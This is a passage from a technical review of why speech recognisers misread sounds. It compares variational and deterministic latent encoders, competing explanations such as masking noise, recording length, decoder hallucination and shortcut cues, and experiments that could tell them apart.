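The first-order terms cancel because the noise is equally likely to point in opposite directions. The sum of second derivatives measures curvature, so training with noise amounts to training without noise and adding a penalty on curvature.

In the earlier example with "s" centred at 0, "t" centred at 4 and the boundary at 2, the loss for an "s" frame is $\log(1 + e^{z-2})$. Its curvature is the probability of "s" multiplied by the probability of "t". Noise with a width of 0.5 adds these amounts:

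| Latent value of the "s" frame | Loss without noise | Added by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (on the boundary) | 0.693 | 0.031 |
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.013 |
| −3 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The penalty is largest at the boundary, so noise adds to the pressure during training to keep the "s" vectors away from it. A variational encoder could make a recogniser more robust in this way.

Noise can also correct a badly placed boundary. If the boundary were at 1, about 2% of the draws for the "s" frame at 0 would land on the wrong side, while the "t" draws would almost never land near it. Training would push the boundary towards the middle of the gap, and a near-duplicate at 1.25 would then get the right label.

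However, this does not correct the error for the near-duplicate at 2.5, which is the kind Nan and colleagues describe. If "s" and "t" are equally common and receive equal noise, the best boundary stays at 2, so the near-duplicate is still on the "t" side. With a width of 0.5, only about one "s" draw in 3.5 million reaches 2.5, so the head gets almost no training on "s" there. With a width of 1.5, many more draws would reach it, but 9% of the draws for the "s" frame at 0 would also land beyond the boundary.

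The noise is also random, so, like the random shifts discussed earlier, it hardly moves a vector towards any particular boundary. In many dimensions, its samples fall only in a thin shell around each centre.

To remove the error at 2.5, training would have to make the encoder place the near-duplicate closer to 0. The KL term may help indirectly, since with a fixed prior it penalizes spreading the centres far apart. But the encoder still computes the centre for a new recording deterministically, and the objective doesn't specify how far apart the centres of two similar recordings should be. The search for holes in variational text models also found places where a small step changed the decoded text abruptly, even though those models were trained with latent noise.

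### Dimensions full of noise

The opposite failure is posterior collapse, in which the encoder's distribution in some dimension equals the prior for every input. Samples in that dimension cover the prior perfectly but carry no information about the input.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in CALM, a language model from WeChat AI that predicts vectors instead of tokens. An autoencoder compresses each group of four tokens into one vector, a generator predicts the next vector, and the decoder turns the predicted vector back into text. With a deterministic encoder trained only on reconstruction, ten latent dimensions were enough to recover over 99.9% of the tokens. But Shao and colleagues call these vectors brittle, because a small error by the generator can make the decoder output completely unrelated tokens.

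They compared several ways of training the autoencoder, using 128 dimensions and the same generator each time. The score is BrierLM, which measures how well the generator's samples predict real text (higher is better):

| Autoencoder training | BrierLM |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 3.99 |
| With a plain KL term | 3.48 |
| With a clipped KL term | 4.13 |
| Clipped KL term and hidden input tokens | 4.55 |
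| Clipped KL term and latent dropout | 4.46 |
| Clipped KL term and both | 4.70 |

The plain variational encoder did worse than the deterministic one. Shao and colleagues found that 71 of its 128 dimensions had collapsed to pure noise, which disturbed the training of the generator. To prevent this, they clipped the KL term at a minimum of 0.5 in each dimension:

$$\sum_{d} \max(0.5,\; \mathrm{KL}_d).$$

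Pushing a dimension's KL below 0.5 then brings no further reward, so the encoder has no reason to give up that dimension entirely.

Clipping raised the score to 4.13, only 0.14 above the deterministic encoder. The other 0.57 of the total gain came from hiding 15% of the input tokens and setting 15% of the latent numbers to zero at random before decoding, neither of which requires a variational encoder. Shao and colleagues do not report results for a deterministic encoder trained with these two techniques, so the comparison does not show how much the distributions contribute to the best result.

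The final autoencoder tolerated a lot of noise. Its distributions had a width of about 0.3, and the decoder still recovered more than 99.9% of the tokens from random draws. A small weight on the KL term helped the generator, but at a weight of 0.1, reconstruction accuracy fell to about 99% and the score dropped sharply. These results are evidence about the decoder problem, because the comparison only tests how well the decoder handles the generator's mistakes.

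### A variational recogniser on familiar speech

In *LV-CTC*, Fujita, Watanabe and colleagues (2024) built and tested a recogniser that combines CTC with continuous latent distributions. Unlike Nan and colleagues, they wanted the latent vectors to capture how the symbols in a transcript depend on one another, which CTC does not model.

One part of their encoder computes a prior from the recording alone. The other, which is mainly for training, computes a distribution from the recording and the correct transcript. The KL term pulls the two distributions together, so the prior learns to predict what the transcript would have added. To transcribe new speech, the recogniser can use the prior to produce a first transcript, then feed that transcript to the other part and repeat.

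Fujita and colleagues trained on 100 hours of Librispeech and, in a separate experiment, on recordings of TED talks. The table gives word error rates in percent. The intermediate loss is an additional CTC loss on layers in the middle of the network, and self-conditioned CTC also feeds the predictions from those layers into the later ones:

| Recogniser | Librispeech, easier test set | Librispeech, harder test set | TED talks |
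|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CTC | 6.9 | 19.8 | 7.8 |
| CTC with intermediate loss | 6.8 | 18.9 | 7.5 |
| Self-conditioned CTC | 6.4 | 19.1 | 7.7 |
| LV-CTC, one pass | 6.5 | 18.9 | 7.6 |
| LV-CTC, three iterations | 6.1 | 17.2 | 7.2 |

In a single pass, LV-CTC performed better than plain CTC but only about as well as the deterministic variants. It also appears to have used the intermediate loss, so its advantage over plain CTC may not come from mapping inputs to distributions. It did need fewer layers for a single pass, 15 compared with 18 in the deterministic CTC models.

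The iterations brought a clearer improvement but took about twice the computing time. This is consistent with the aim of capturing dependencies between symbols, because the recogniser can revise its transcript after completing a first attempt. Any benefit from filling gaps in the latent space would already have appeared in the first pass. Iteration was also fragile, and in one configuration of layers it raised the error rate on the harder development set from 22.8% to 90.3%.

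The training losses make LV-CTC an even weaker test of premise 5. To keep training stable, Fujita and colleagues added a CTC loss computed from the centre of the prior, without noise. In the version with the intermediate loss, this deterministic loss had nine times the weight of the CTC loss on random draws. The prior is also a network that takes each recording as input, so it can match the encoder's distribution at any width. Fujita and colleagues switch off the KL term whenever it falls below 0.5, but this doesn't keep the distributions wide, and they do not report the widths the model learned.

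The test sets also do not contain unfamiliar speech in the sense meant here. Even the harder Librispeech set comes from the same collection of audiobooks as the training data, and the recogniser tested on TED talks had also trained on TED talks.

### Variational models in new conditions

Two studies of noisy speech come closer. Hsu and Glass (2018), in *Extracting Domain Invariant Features by Unsupervised Learning for Robust Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on clean speech and tested it on recordings with added noise and a different type of microphone. They compared ordinary filter-bank features, which describe the energy in different frequency bands, with features from two variational autoencoders. One was a standard model, and the other was a factorised model that separates what stays constant throughout an utterance, such as the speaker and the room, from what changes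 between short segments, such as the speech sounds. The recogniser received only the changing information from the factorised model.

| Features | Clean speech | Noise and different microphone | Average of all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter banks | 3.21% | 82.39% | 65.64% |
| Standard variational autoencoder | 4.35% | 53.77% | 40.31% |
| Factorised variational autoencoder | 4.54% | 38.50% | 26.58% |

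With more layers, the factorised model reached an average of 24.30%. The improvements are very large, but the autoencoders had trained on untranscribed noisy speech, so the test conditions were not new to them. Both autoencoders are variational, so the difference of almost 14 points between the last two rows must come from something other than mapping inputs to distributions. Hsu and Glass attribute it to removing information about the speaker and the surroundings. The comparison does not include a deterministic autoencoder, so it doesn't show how much of the first improvement depended on distributions. The recogniser also received the centre and variance of each distribution as fixed numbers, rather than random draws from it.

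*VIB-AVSR* (Arora, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests a variational recogniser on noise absent from its training. The system transcribes speech from sound and a video of the speaker's lips. A frozen Whisper encoder processes the sound, and Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters, writes the transcript. Variational layers follow the fourth and eighth layers of the language model and act only on the vectors that represent sound.

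These layers implement an information bottleneck, which looks for latent vectors $Z$ that maximise

$$I(Z; Y) - \beta\, I(Z; X).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information one variable carries about another. A good $Z$ therefore carries a lot of information about the transcript $Y$ but little else about the recording $X$. Neither mutual information can be calculated directly, so Arora and colleagues train on a lower bound that again consists of a prediction term and a KL term. Their prior is learned, but all recordings share it, so it cannot match each recording's distribution.

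The bottleneck is meant to discard the differences between a clean and a noisy version of a word, not to fill gaps. Discarding them would put the two versions close together. That could fix the near-duplicate at 2.5 in the earlier example, if the bottleneck discards the right differences.

When trained only on clean speech, the variational system had lower average error rates in noise than the ordinary one:

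| Test condition | Without variational layers | With variational layers |
|---|---|---|
| Babble, average of five noise levels | 23.07% | 21.09% |
| Other speech, average of five noise levels | 16.20% | 15.05% |
| Other speech, at −10 decibels | 42.13% | 37.44% |
| Other speech, at 0 decibels | 5.30% | 5.36% |
| No added noise | 2.34% | 2.42% |

Most of the improvement with interfering speech came at the loudest setting, −10 decibels, where that speech has about three times the amplitude of the speaker's voice. With babble, nearly all of the improvement came at the three levels where the noise was louder than the speaker. Recordings this noisy are not near-duplicates of anything in the training data. The variational layers still helped with babble at the quieter levels, but they did not help when interfering speech was only as loud as the speaker or when there was no added noise.

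The comparison system lacks the additional layers, so some of the gain may come from their extra parameters. During transcription, the layers use only the centre of each distribution and work like ordinary deterministic layers. The results are also somewhat inconsistent. After training with noise, the system with the additional layers has an error rate of 25.63% for babble at −5 decibels in the main results, but 24.61% in a later comparison that appears to use the same settings. The ordinary system's error rate is 27.55%, so the gain in the main results is only about twice the difference between those two figures.

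Arora and colleagues also kept part of the original vectors, since each variational layer outputs the average of its random draw and the deterministic vector it received. When they passed on only the draw, the error rate rose from 2.38% to 4.58% on noise-free speech, and from 14.86% to 19.54% on average across noise-free speech and all babble levels. They suspect that the draws had lost too much information. Increasing the KL weight tenfold had a similar effect, with an error rate of 4.25% on noise-free speech. So in this system, some randomness helped in very loud conditions, but mapping the sound entirely to distributions made transcription worse.

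Chao and colleagues also tested the earlier method, "variational CTC", under a change of domain, training it on eight million synthetic images of words and testing it on words in real photographs. Its hidden variable is a binary choice at each position between outputting a blank and outputting a character. Because this variable isn't continuous, the method can't fill gaps in a continuous latent space, but it shows what variational training can improve for other reasons.

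The variational version of CTC made about as many errors as plain CTC, but its confidence scores were much more useful for flagging them. On four sets of photographs, the share of words it read completely correctly was between 0.9 percentage points lower and 0.3 points higher than with plain CTC. When uncertain answers could be rejected so that 98% of the accepted ones were correct, plain CTC could accept and read 34.3% of the words in one collection of street photographs, compared with 85.1% for the variational version. A version that separated blanks from characters without variational inference reached 57.7%. On another collection, that version did slightly better than the variational one, at 68.7% against 66.4%.

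### Smoothing a deterministic encoder

Developers can also train a deterministic encoder to tolerate small changes. Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, do this in Cosmos, a system that generates latent vectors and decodes them into text. It starts from the vectors of BERT, a frozen language model, and compresses them. When they trained the autoencoder only to reproduce its input, it could compress 512 tokens into 16 vectors and recover every token. But the generator produced poor text from this latent space, so they added several measures:

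- They trained the autoencoder to reproduce the original BERT vectors as well as the words.
- They hid 30% of the BERT vectors, or added Gaussian noise to them, and trained the autoencoder to recover the originals.
- They set 40% of the numbers in each latent vector to zero before decoding.

The table shows the effect of adding these measures one after another. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1:

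| Training of the autoencoder | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the words only | 0.294 | 71.5 |
| Also reproducing the BERT vectors | 0.464 | 57.1 |
| Also hiding BERT vectors | 0.586 | 42.8 |
| Also adding noise to BERT vectors | 0.767 | 33.6 |
| Also latent dropout | 0.836 | 30.2 |

With all the measures in place, the decoder could reconstruct text almost perfectly from latent vectors with added Gaussian noise of width 1. Text decoded from points between two training examples also degraded more slowly than with the basic autoencoder. A deterministic encoder can therefore have a latent space that is smooth in the ways Nan and colleagues expect from a variational one.

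Meshchaninov and colleagues also tried a variational encoder with various weights on the KL term. The row with a weight of zero has the same scores as the model with noise but without latent dropout:

| KL weight | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.767 | 33.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.764 | 33.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.765 | 32.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.658 | 39.6 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 677.1 |

At best, the KL term lowered perplexity slightly, and latent dropout helped more. The paper concludes that a variational prior offers no clear advantage. However, the model tested already tolerated noise, and a KL term might help more in a model without the other measures. The result still fits the CALM comparison, where hiding tokens and latent dropout also produced most of the improvement.

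During training, the same input reaches many places in the latent space of Cosmos, as it does in wav2vec 2.0. The noise added to the BERT vectors is about as strong as the vectors themselves.

Whether noise is added before or after encoding matters more for near-duplicates. Latent noise covers an area around the original recording's latent vector, but the encoder may map a near-duplicate outside that area. Changing the input before encoding trains the model on the changed recording's own latent vector, with the correct label. In the "s" and "t" example, the encoder would map the changed recording to 2.5, and training could correct the error by moving either the boundary or the latent vector. This only works if the changes made in training resemble those in real speech. Hiding stretches of a recording, for instance, may do little to prepare a recogniser for a new accent.

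Another deterministic approach is to train directly on the distances between recordings. *Contrastive Regularization for Accent-Robust ASR* (2026) adds a contrastive loss to a recogniser trained with CTC. The loss works on the average latent vector of each utterance and uses the transcripts to determine which utterances belong together. Unlike either of the variational CTC losses, it explicitly trains the encoder to place the same words, spoken in different accents, near one another. But it acts on whole-utterance averages, so it does not control the position of the single frame that carries the letter "s".

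## Other explanations of the same errors, and how to tell them apart

A recogniser can write "t" for "s" even if its latent space has no harmful gaps. The sound may be too unclear for any model to identify. The recording may be much longer than those in the training data, the decoder may write a likely phrase instead of the spoken one, or the model may rely on a cue that worked only in training. Some of these causes are alternatives to the explanation by Nan and colleagues, while others could explain why a latent vector ends up in an uncovered region.

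### Sounds that no encoder could separate

Noise or echo can remove the difference between two sounds. If a recording $X$ is compatible with several letters $y$, even a perfect recogniser gets it wrong with a probability of at least

$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid X).$$

No encoder can lower this limit, because an encoder computes its latent vectors from $X$ and cannot restore information that $X$ lacks. Suppose "s" and "t" are equally common and differ only in one acoustic measurement, which without noise is 0 for "s" and 4 for "t". The best possible error rate is 0.003% if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 16% if it has a standard deviation of 2.

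In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), Whisper wrote "zit" for "sit" and "bad" for "bat" in some of the echoing-room recordings it transcribed worst. We would expect unclear sounds to cause such confusions, but they don't prove that the recordings had lost the information needed to tell the words apart. Human errors don't prove it either, because some listeners can understand speech that others miss. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, sighted listeners understood 60% of Arabic speech when the noise was 10 decibels louder than the speaker, and blind listeners understood 85%.

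De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, provide a better test. They played noisy English speech to 20 people and several recognisers, then repeated the test after noise-removal software had processed the recordings. The table shows the share of words transcribed correctly, minus a deduction for inserted words:

| Listener or recogniser | Clean | Noisy | After the best noise removal |
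|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% |

Noise removal raised the accuracy of wav2vec 2.0 by 11 points. The software's only input was the noisy recording, so the recording must have contained enough information to avoid many of the errors. Parakeet's 95.0% accuracy also suggests this, although Parakeet may have predicted some words from their context. Masking therefore explains at most some of the errors that wav2vec 2.0 made in noise.

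If the training data include similar noise, an "s" masked by noise should land where the training frames of "s" and "t" overlap. That region is well covered, so the ambiguous sound would explain the error better than a gap would. If the model has only trained on clean speech, the masked frame may land in an empty region, but adding training examples there would only teach the model that both letters are possible.

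In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, Novosad (2026) looked for unused information inside a CTC recogniser. He drew 16 candidate transcripts for each recording in the harder Librispeech development set. Always choosing the best candidate would have lowered the word error rate from 6.02% to 4.44%. None of eleven methods based on the recogniser's probabilities or latent vectors made a statistically significant improvement. Using RoBERTa, a separate language model, to help choose among 128 candidates lowered the error rate on the harder test set from 5.96% to 5.42%.

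Novosad concludes that the recogniser lacks knowledge of language, not of sound. The result is consistent with errors caused by unclear sounds, because the surrounding words can help identify an ambiguous sound. It is also consistent with errors caused by gaps in the latent space, because a recogniser that is confidently wrong in a gap would also give the wrong transcript a high score.

### Short recordings in training, long ones in use

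A recogniser can fail on familiar sounds because the recording is much longer than those it trained on. Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio*. They used RNN transducers, which resemble CTC recognisers but add a prediction network that takes the previous output symbols into account. One model, trained on YouTube segments of at most 15.36 seconds, left out many words when transcribing whole videos, and left out more as training continued.

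To find the cause, Chiu and colleagues trained another model on short voice searches for 50,000 steps, then continued training all or part of it. They tested it on synthetic audiobooks with a median length of 62 seconds. The word error rate was 45.1% when they continued training the whole model and 48.7% when they continued training only the encoder, but 14.0% when they continued training only the prediction network. They concluded that the encoder had overfitted to the short recordings.

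They also made clips of 10 to 29 seconds, all starting at the beginning of the same video. The first five time steps contained no speech, so the model should have output blanks there whatever the clip's length. After 50,000 training steps, the probability of a blank was similar at all lengths. After 200,000, it varied widely, especially in clips longer than 15 seconds.

Chiu and colleagues tried two remedies. They changed the training by hiding parts of the input, varying the network's starting state and adding noise to its weights. They also left the trained model as it was and cut long recordings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. These are some of the word error rates:

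| Training data | Test recordings | Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short YouTube segments | Videos of up to 30 minutes | Changed training | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| Short YouTube segments | Videos of up to 30 minutes | Overlapping pieces | 22.3% | 17.0% |
| Voice searches | Videos of 2 to 10 minutes | Changed training | 67.0% | 25.3% |
| Librispeech | Videos of 2 to 10 minutes | Overlapping pieces | 99.8% | 33.0% |

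Cutting the Librispeech recordings into shorter pieces reduced deletions from 99.5% to 3.6% of the words. The model and the speech stayed the same, so length caused nearly all the deletions, rather than other differences between audiobooks and videos. Most of the remaining errors were substitutions, usually by similar-sounding words. Chiu and colleagues attribute these substitutions to the limited vocabulary of the training data.

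A recording's length can cause errors by moving vectors into uncovered regions of the latent space. An encoder that carries information across the whole recording may map a familiar sound to a region that no short recording reached. It may instead map the sound into the cluster of blanks, which is well covered. Chiu and colleagues did not measure where the vectors went. Researchers could find out by encoding the same moment of speech both in the full recording and in a 16-second piece, then comparing the distances to the nearest training frames.

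### Likely text from uninformative sound

Many recognisers, including Whisper, write one token at a time and base each on both the sound and the text so far. If the sound $X$ tells the decoder nothing, then

$$p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, X) \approx p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

and the model writes whatever was common in its training transcripts.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper 301,317 files of noise, silence and everyday sounds without speech. It produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data.

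The particular sound had little influence on the text. When 200 files were cut or extended to fixed lengths, Whisper invented text for 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second ones. At most 31% of the invented texts matched Whisper's output for the original file. Adding sounds before or after speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly also caused errors. With 30 seconds of added sound, invented or endlessly repeated text was detected in about 45% of the transcripts. Removing the parts without speech before transcription almost eliminated the problem.

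Invented text is much rarer in ordinary use. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an estimate that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contain unsupported content.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that a linear classifier could use the encoder's vectors to identify the inputs that lead to invented text. Shifting these vectors reduced the share of non-speech files with invented text from 72.6% to 14.1% in a small version of Whisper. The position of the vectors should matter little if the decoder is the cause. The encoder therefore influences whether invented text appears, although the decoder's tendencies explain which phrases are used.

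These inputs may lie in an uncovered region, where the decoder falls back on common phrases. They may also lie in a well-covered region with bad labels, if many training videos ended in silence with a caption such as "thanks for watching". In either case, this explanation applies less to a plain CTC recogniser, whose output head does not use its previous letters.

### Cues that worked only in the training data

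A model can learn a cue that predicts the right label in its training data but not elsewhere. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, document a case in two recognisers that transcribe phonemes. Each recording in the training data, about 17,000 hours of speech, contained only one language, so the language of the rest of the recording reliably predicted which phonemes could occur. This cue fails when a speaker switches languages mid-sentence.

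Yanuka and colleagues tested the recognisers on sentences that switch between English and another language. They measured how often each recogniser preserved phonemes found in only one of the two languages, and reported the result for the language it handled worse. PhoneticXeus, which uses CTC, preserved 64.5% of these phonemes when it received each part of the sentence separately, but 13.8% when it received the whole sentence. In one example, an English "r" became a French one.

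They then caused the same errors in recordings of a single language. In several layers, they set the 15 dimensions of each latent vector that encode the language, less than 2% of the total, to their average values for another language. The recognisers stopped recognising 86% to 88% of the phonemes found only in the original language that they had recognised before. Shifting the vectors by the same amount in 15 random dimensions had almost no effect.

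The misread vectors in this experiment had moved towards another language's training data, so they could cause errors without landing in a gap. A gap may still contribute when the recogniser's estimate blends two languages. Yanuka and colleagues set the language part to the average of all 16 languages, which may lie in a region with few training frames, and the loss was about half as large as with a specific language.

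Silence can be another misleading cue. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, trained classifiers to detect illnesses from wav2vec 2.0 vectors. On recordings of people with and without dysarthria, the classifier scored 0.90 out of 1 using only the silent parts and 0.87 using the full recordings. It may have recognised the recording conditions instead of the disorder. But the test set contained only about three speakers, and on one collection of Parkinson's recordings, the score was only 0.46 with silence, against 0.74 with full recordings.

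Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tested synthetic-speech detectors trained on data in which real and synthetic recordings had different amounts of silence. Adding four seconds of silence to the end of the synthetic recordings multiplied one detector's error cost by about 45. The error cost of a detector trained with random trimming of silence rose by only 39%, but it had started about 50 times as high as the first detector's.

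Adding silence to the start had an even larger effect, but that result is harder to interpret. The detectors take in only about four seconds of audio, so the added silence may have pushed out nearly all the speech.

### Comparing distances at equal margin and noise

To test whether a recogniser misreads distant frames more often, researchers have to compare equally noisy frames, because noise can increase both the distance and the number of errors. In this invented example, distance has no effect at either noise level:

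| Recordings | Close to training frames | Far from training frames |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 18 errors in 900 frames (2%) | 2 errors in 100 frames (2%) |
| Noisy | 20 errors in 100 frames (20%) | 180 errors in 900 frames (20%) |
| All | 38 errors in 1,000 frames (3.8%) | 182 errors in 1,000 frames (18.2%) |

Anyone who looked only at the last row would conclude that distance makes errors almost five times as common. Cheng and colleagues correlated errors with the distance of accented recordings from the centre of native speech, but did not hold noise or margin constant.

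One way to separate the effects is a logistic regression,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = a + b \cdot \text{distance} + c \cdot \text{margin} + d \cdot \text{noise},$$

which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The explanation based on gaps predicts that $b$ is positive.

For a near-duplicate made by adding noise, researchers can use the margin of the original frame, which, together with the encoder's steepness, determines how much the frame can change before its label does. For other recordings, they can define the margin as the difference between the two highest scores, whichever label is correct. If they defined it as the correct label's score minus the highest wrong score, there would be no errors left for distance to explain, because a frame is misread exactly when that difference is negative.

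Researchers should also measure distance for each frame separately, because Kovalev and Manocha found that noise in pauses can move a clip's average vector a long way without harming the transcript. Before measuring distances, they could follow Herron and colleagues, who kept only the directions that accounted for 95% of the variation between phonemes, to remove differences unrelated to the sound.

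### Replacing a misread vector

Researchers could also replace a misread vector with its nearest training vector and check whether this corrects the label. In the earlier example, the "s" cluster ends at 0.5 and the "t" cluster begins at 3.5. If the decision boundary is at 1, the recogniser misreads an "s" at 1.25, and replacing it with the nearest training vector, the "s" at 0.5, corrects the error. If the boundary is at 2, the recogniser misreads an "s" at 2.5, but replacement does not correct the error because the nearest training vector is the "t" at 3.5.

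The test can therefore detect a badly placed boundary in a gap, but not an encoder that has moved the vector most of the way to the wrong cluster, so a failed replacement would not refute the claim by Nan and colleagues.

Zhou and colleagues came close to this test with kNN-CTC, which gives the vote of the nearest training frames a weight of $\lambda$ and the recogniser's own probabilities the rest:

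$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{CTC}}(y).$$

The stored labels come from the recogniser itself, so retrieval can correct a letter only if the recogniser labels the neighbouring training frames differently from the new frame. In that case, a decision boundary runs between them.

Retrieval corrected about one in eleven substitutions, but these corrections do not show whether that boundary ran through a gap. The remaining errors are not strong evidence against gaps, because the recogniser's own probabilities could still outweigh a correct vote from the retrieved neighbours. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 and recording the distance to each neighbour would make the test much more informative.

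Using correct labels instead of the recogniser's own would help too. *M2R-Whisper* (2024) stores each token of the correct training transcript with a vector from Whisper's last decoder layer. But that vector also depends on the preceding text, so the method cannot show whether the encoder put the sound in the wrong place.

The experiments by Yanuka and colleagues are a good model for the controls. They repaired the transcripts by replacing only the language part of each vector with the value the recogniser computed from a two-second window around it. PhoneticXeus then preserved 43.0% of the phonemes specific to one language, up from 13.8%. Replacing a random part of the same size had no meaningful effect. The repair hardly changed the error rate on single-language speech. A test with training frames should likewise include random shifts of the same length and count how many correct labels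 the replacement makes wrong.

### Training with and without latent noise

Researchers could test the proposed remedy directly by training the same encoder twice, with and without noise added to its latent vectors. They would then test both on new accents, rooms and types of recording, with the noise off so that it cannot cause errors of its own. The noise needs a fixed width, or training may shrink it to almost nothing. LV-CTC does not provide this comparison, because Fujita and colleagues tested it only on familiar kinds of speech and also changed other parts of the recogniser.

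The closest existing result comes from Chiu and colleagues, who added noise to the network's weights instead of its latent vectors. They trained the model on voice searches. These are the word error rates:

| Training | Voice searches | Synthetic audiobooks | YouTube videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.9% | 48.6% | 67.0% |
| Noise in the weights | 4.7% | 31.3% | 59.8% |
| Parts of the input hidden | 4.6% | 16.5% | 52.9% |

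Adding noise to the weights helped a lot on the audiobooks, even though the model had no variational encoder. The audiobooks were acoustically simple but long, which suggests that noise can reduce errors caused by length. Fewer errors after training with latent noise would therefore not be enough to show that gaps had caused them. If gaps were the cause, the corrected frames should also lie at distances from the training vectors that the noise reached during training. Hiding parts of the input helped more than weight noise on both kinds of unfamiliar recording, so a test of latent noise should include a version of the model trained this way.

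### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected results if each explanation were the only cause of the errors:

| Explanation | Distance, at equal margin and noise | Replacement with the nearest training vectors | Latent noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered regions | More errors far from training frames | Corrects errors from badly placed boundaries | Fewer errors at distances the noise reached |
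| Unclear sounds | No effect | Spoils about as many labels as it corrects | No change |
| Unfamiliar length | No effect among recordings of equal length | Corrects few errors, while cutting the recording corrects many | Possibly fewer errors at any distance |
| Likely text from the decoder | No effect | Leaves most invented text in place | No change, or more invented text |
| Misleading cue | No effect, because misread frames lie close to training frames | Leaves the error, because the neighbours share the cue | No change, unless the noise hides the cue |

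If a recording's length or a misleading cue causes errors by moving vectors into gaps, those errors should show the pattern in the first row. Shortening the recording or changing the cue would then show what moved the vectors.

The distance test is the easiest of the three to run, because it requires no new training. For AISHELL-2, a set of 1,000 hours of Mandarin speech, Zhou and colleagues' store of all frames not labelled blank took up only 6.65 gigabytes. Their method already finds the nearest stored frames for each new one, so the main extra work would be recording the distances and identifying which frames the recogniser misread.
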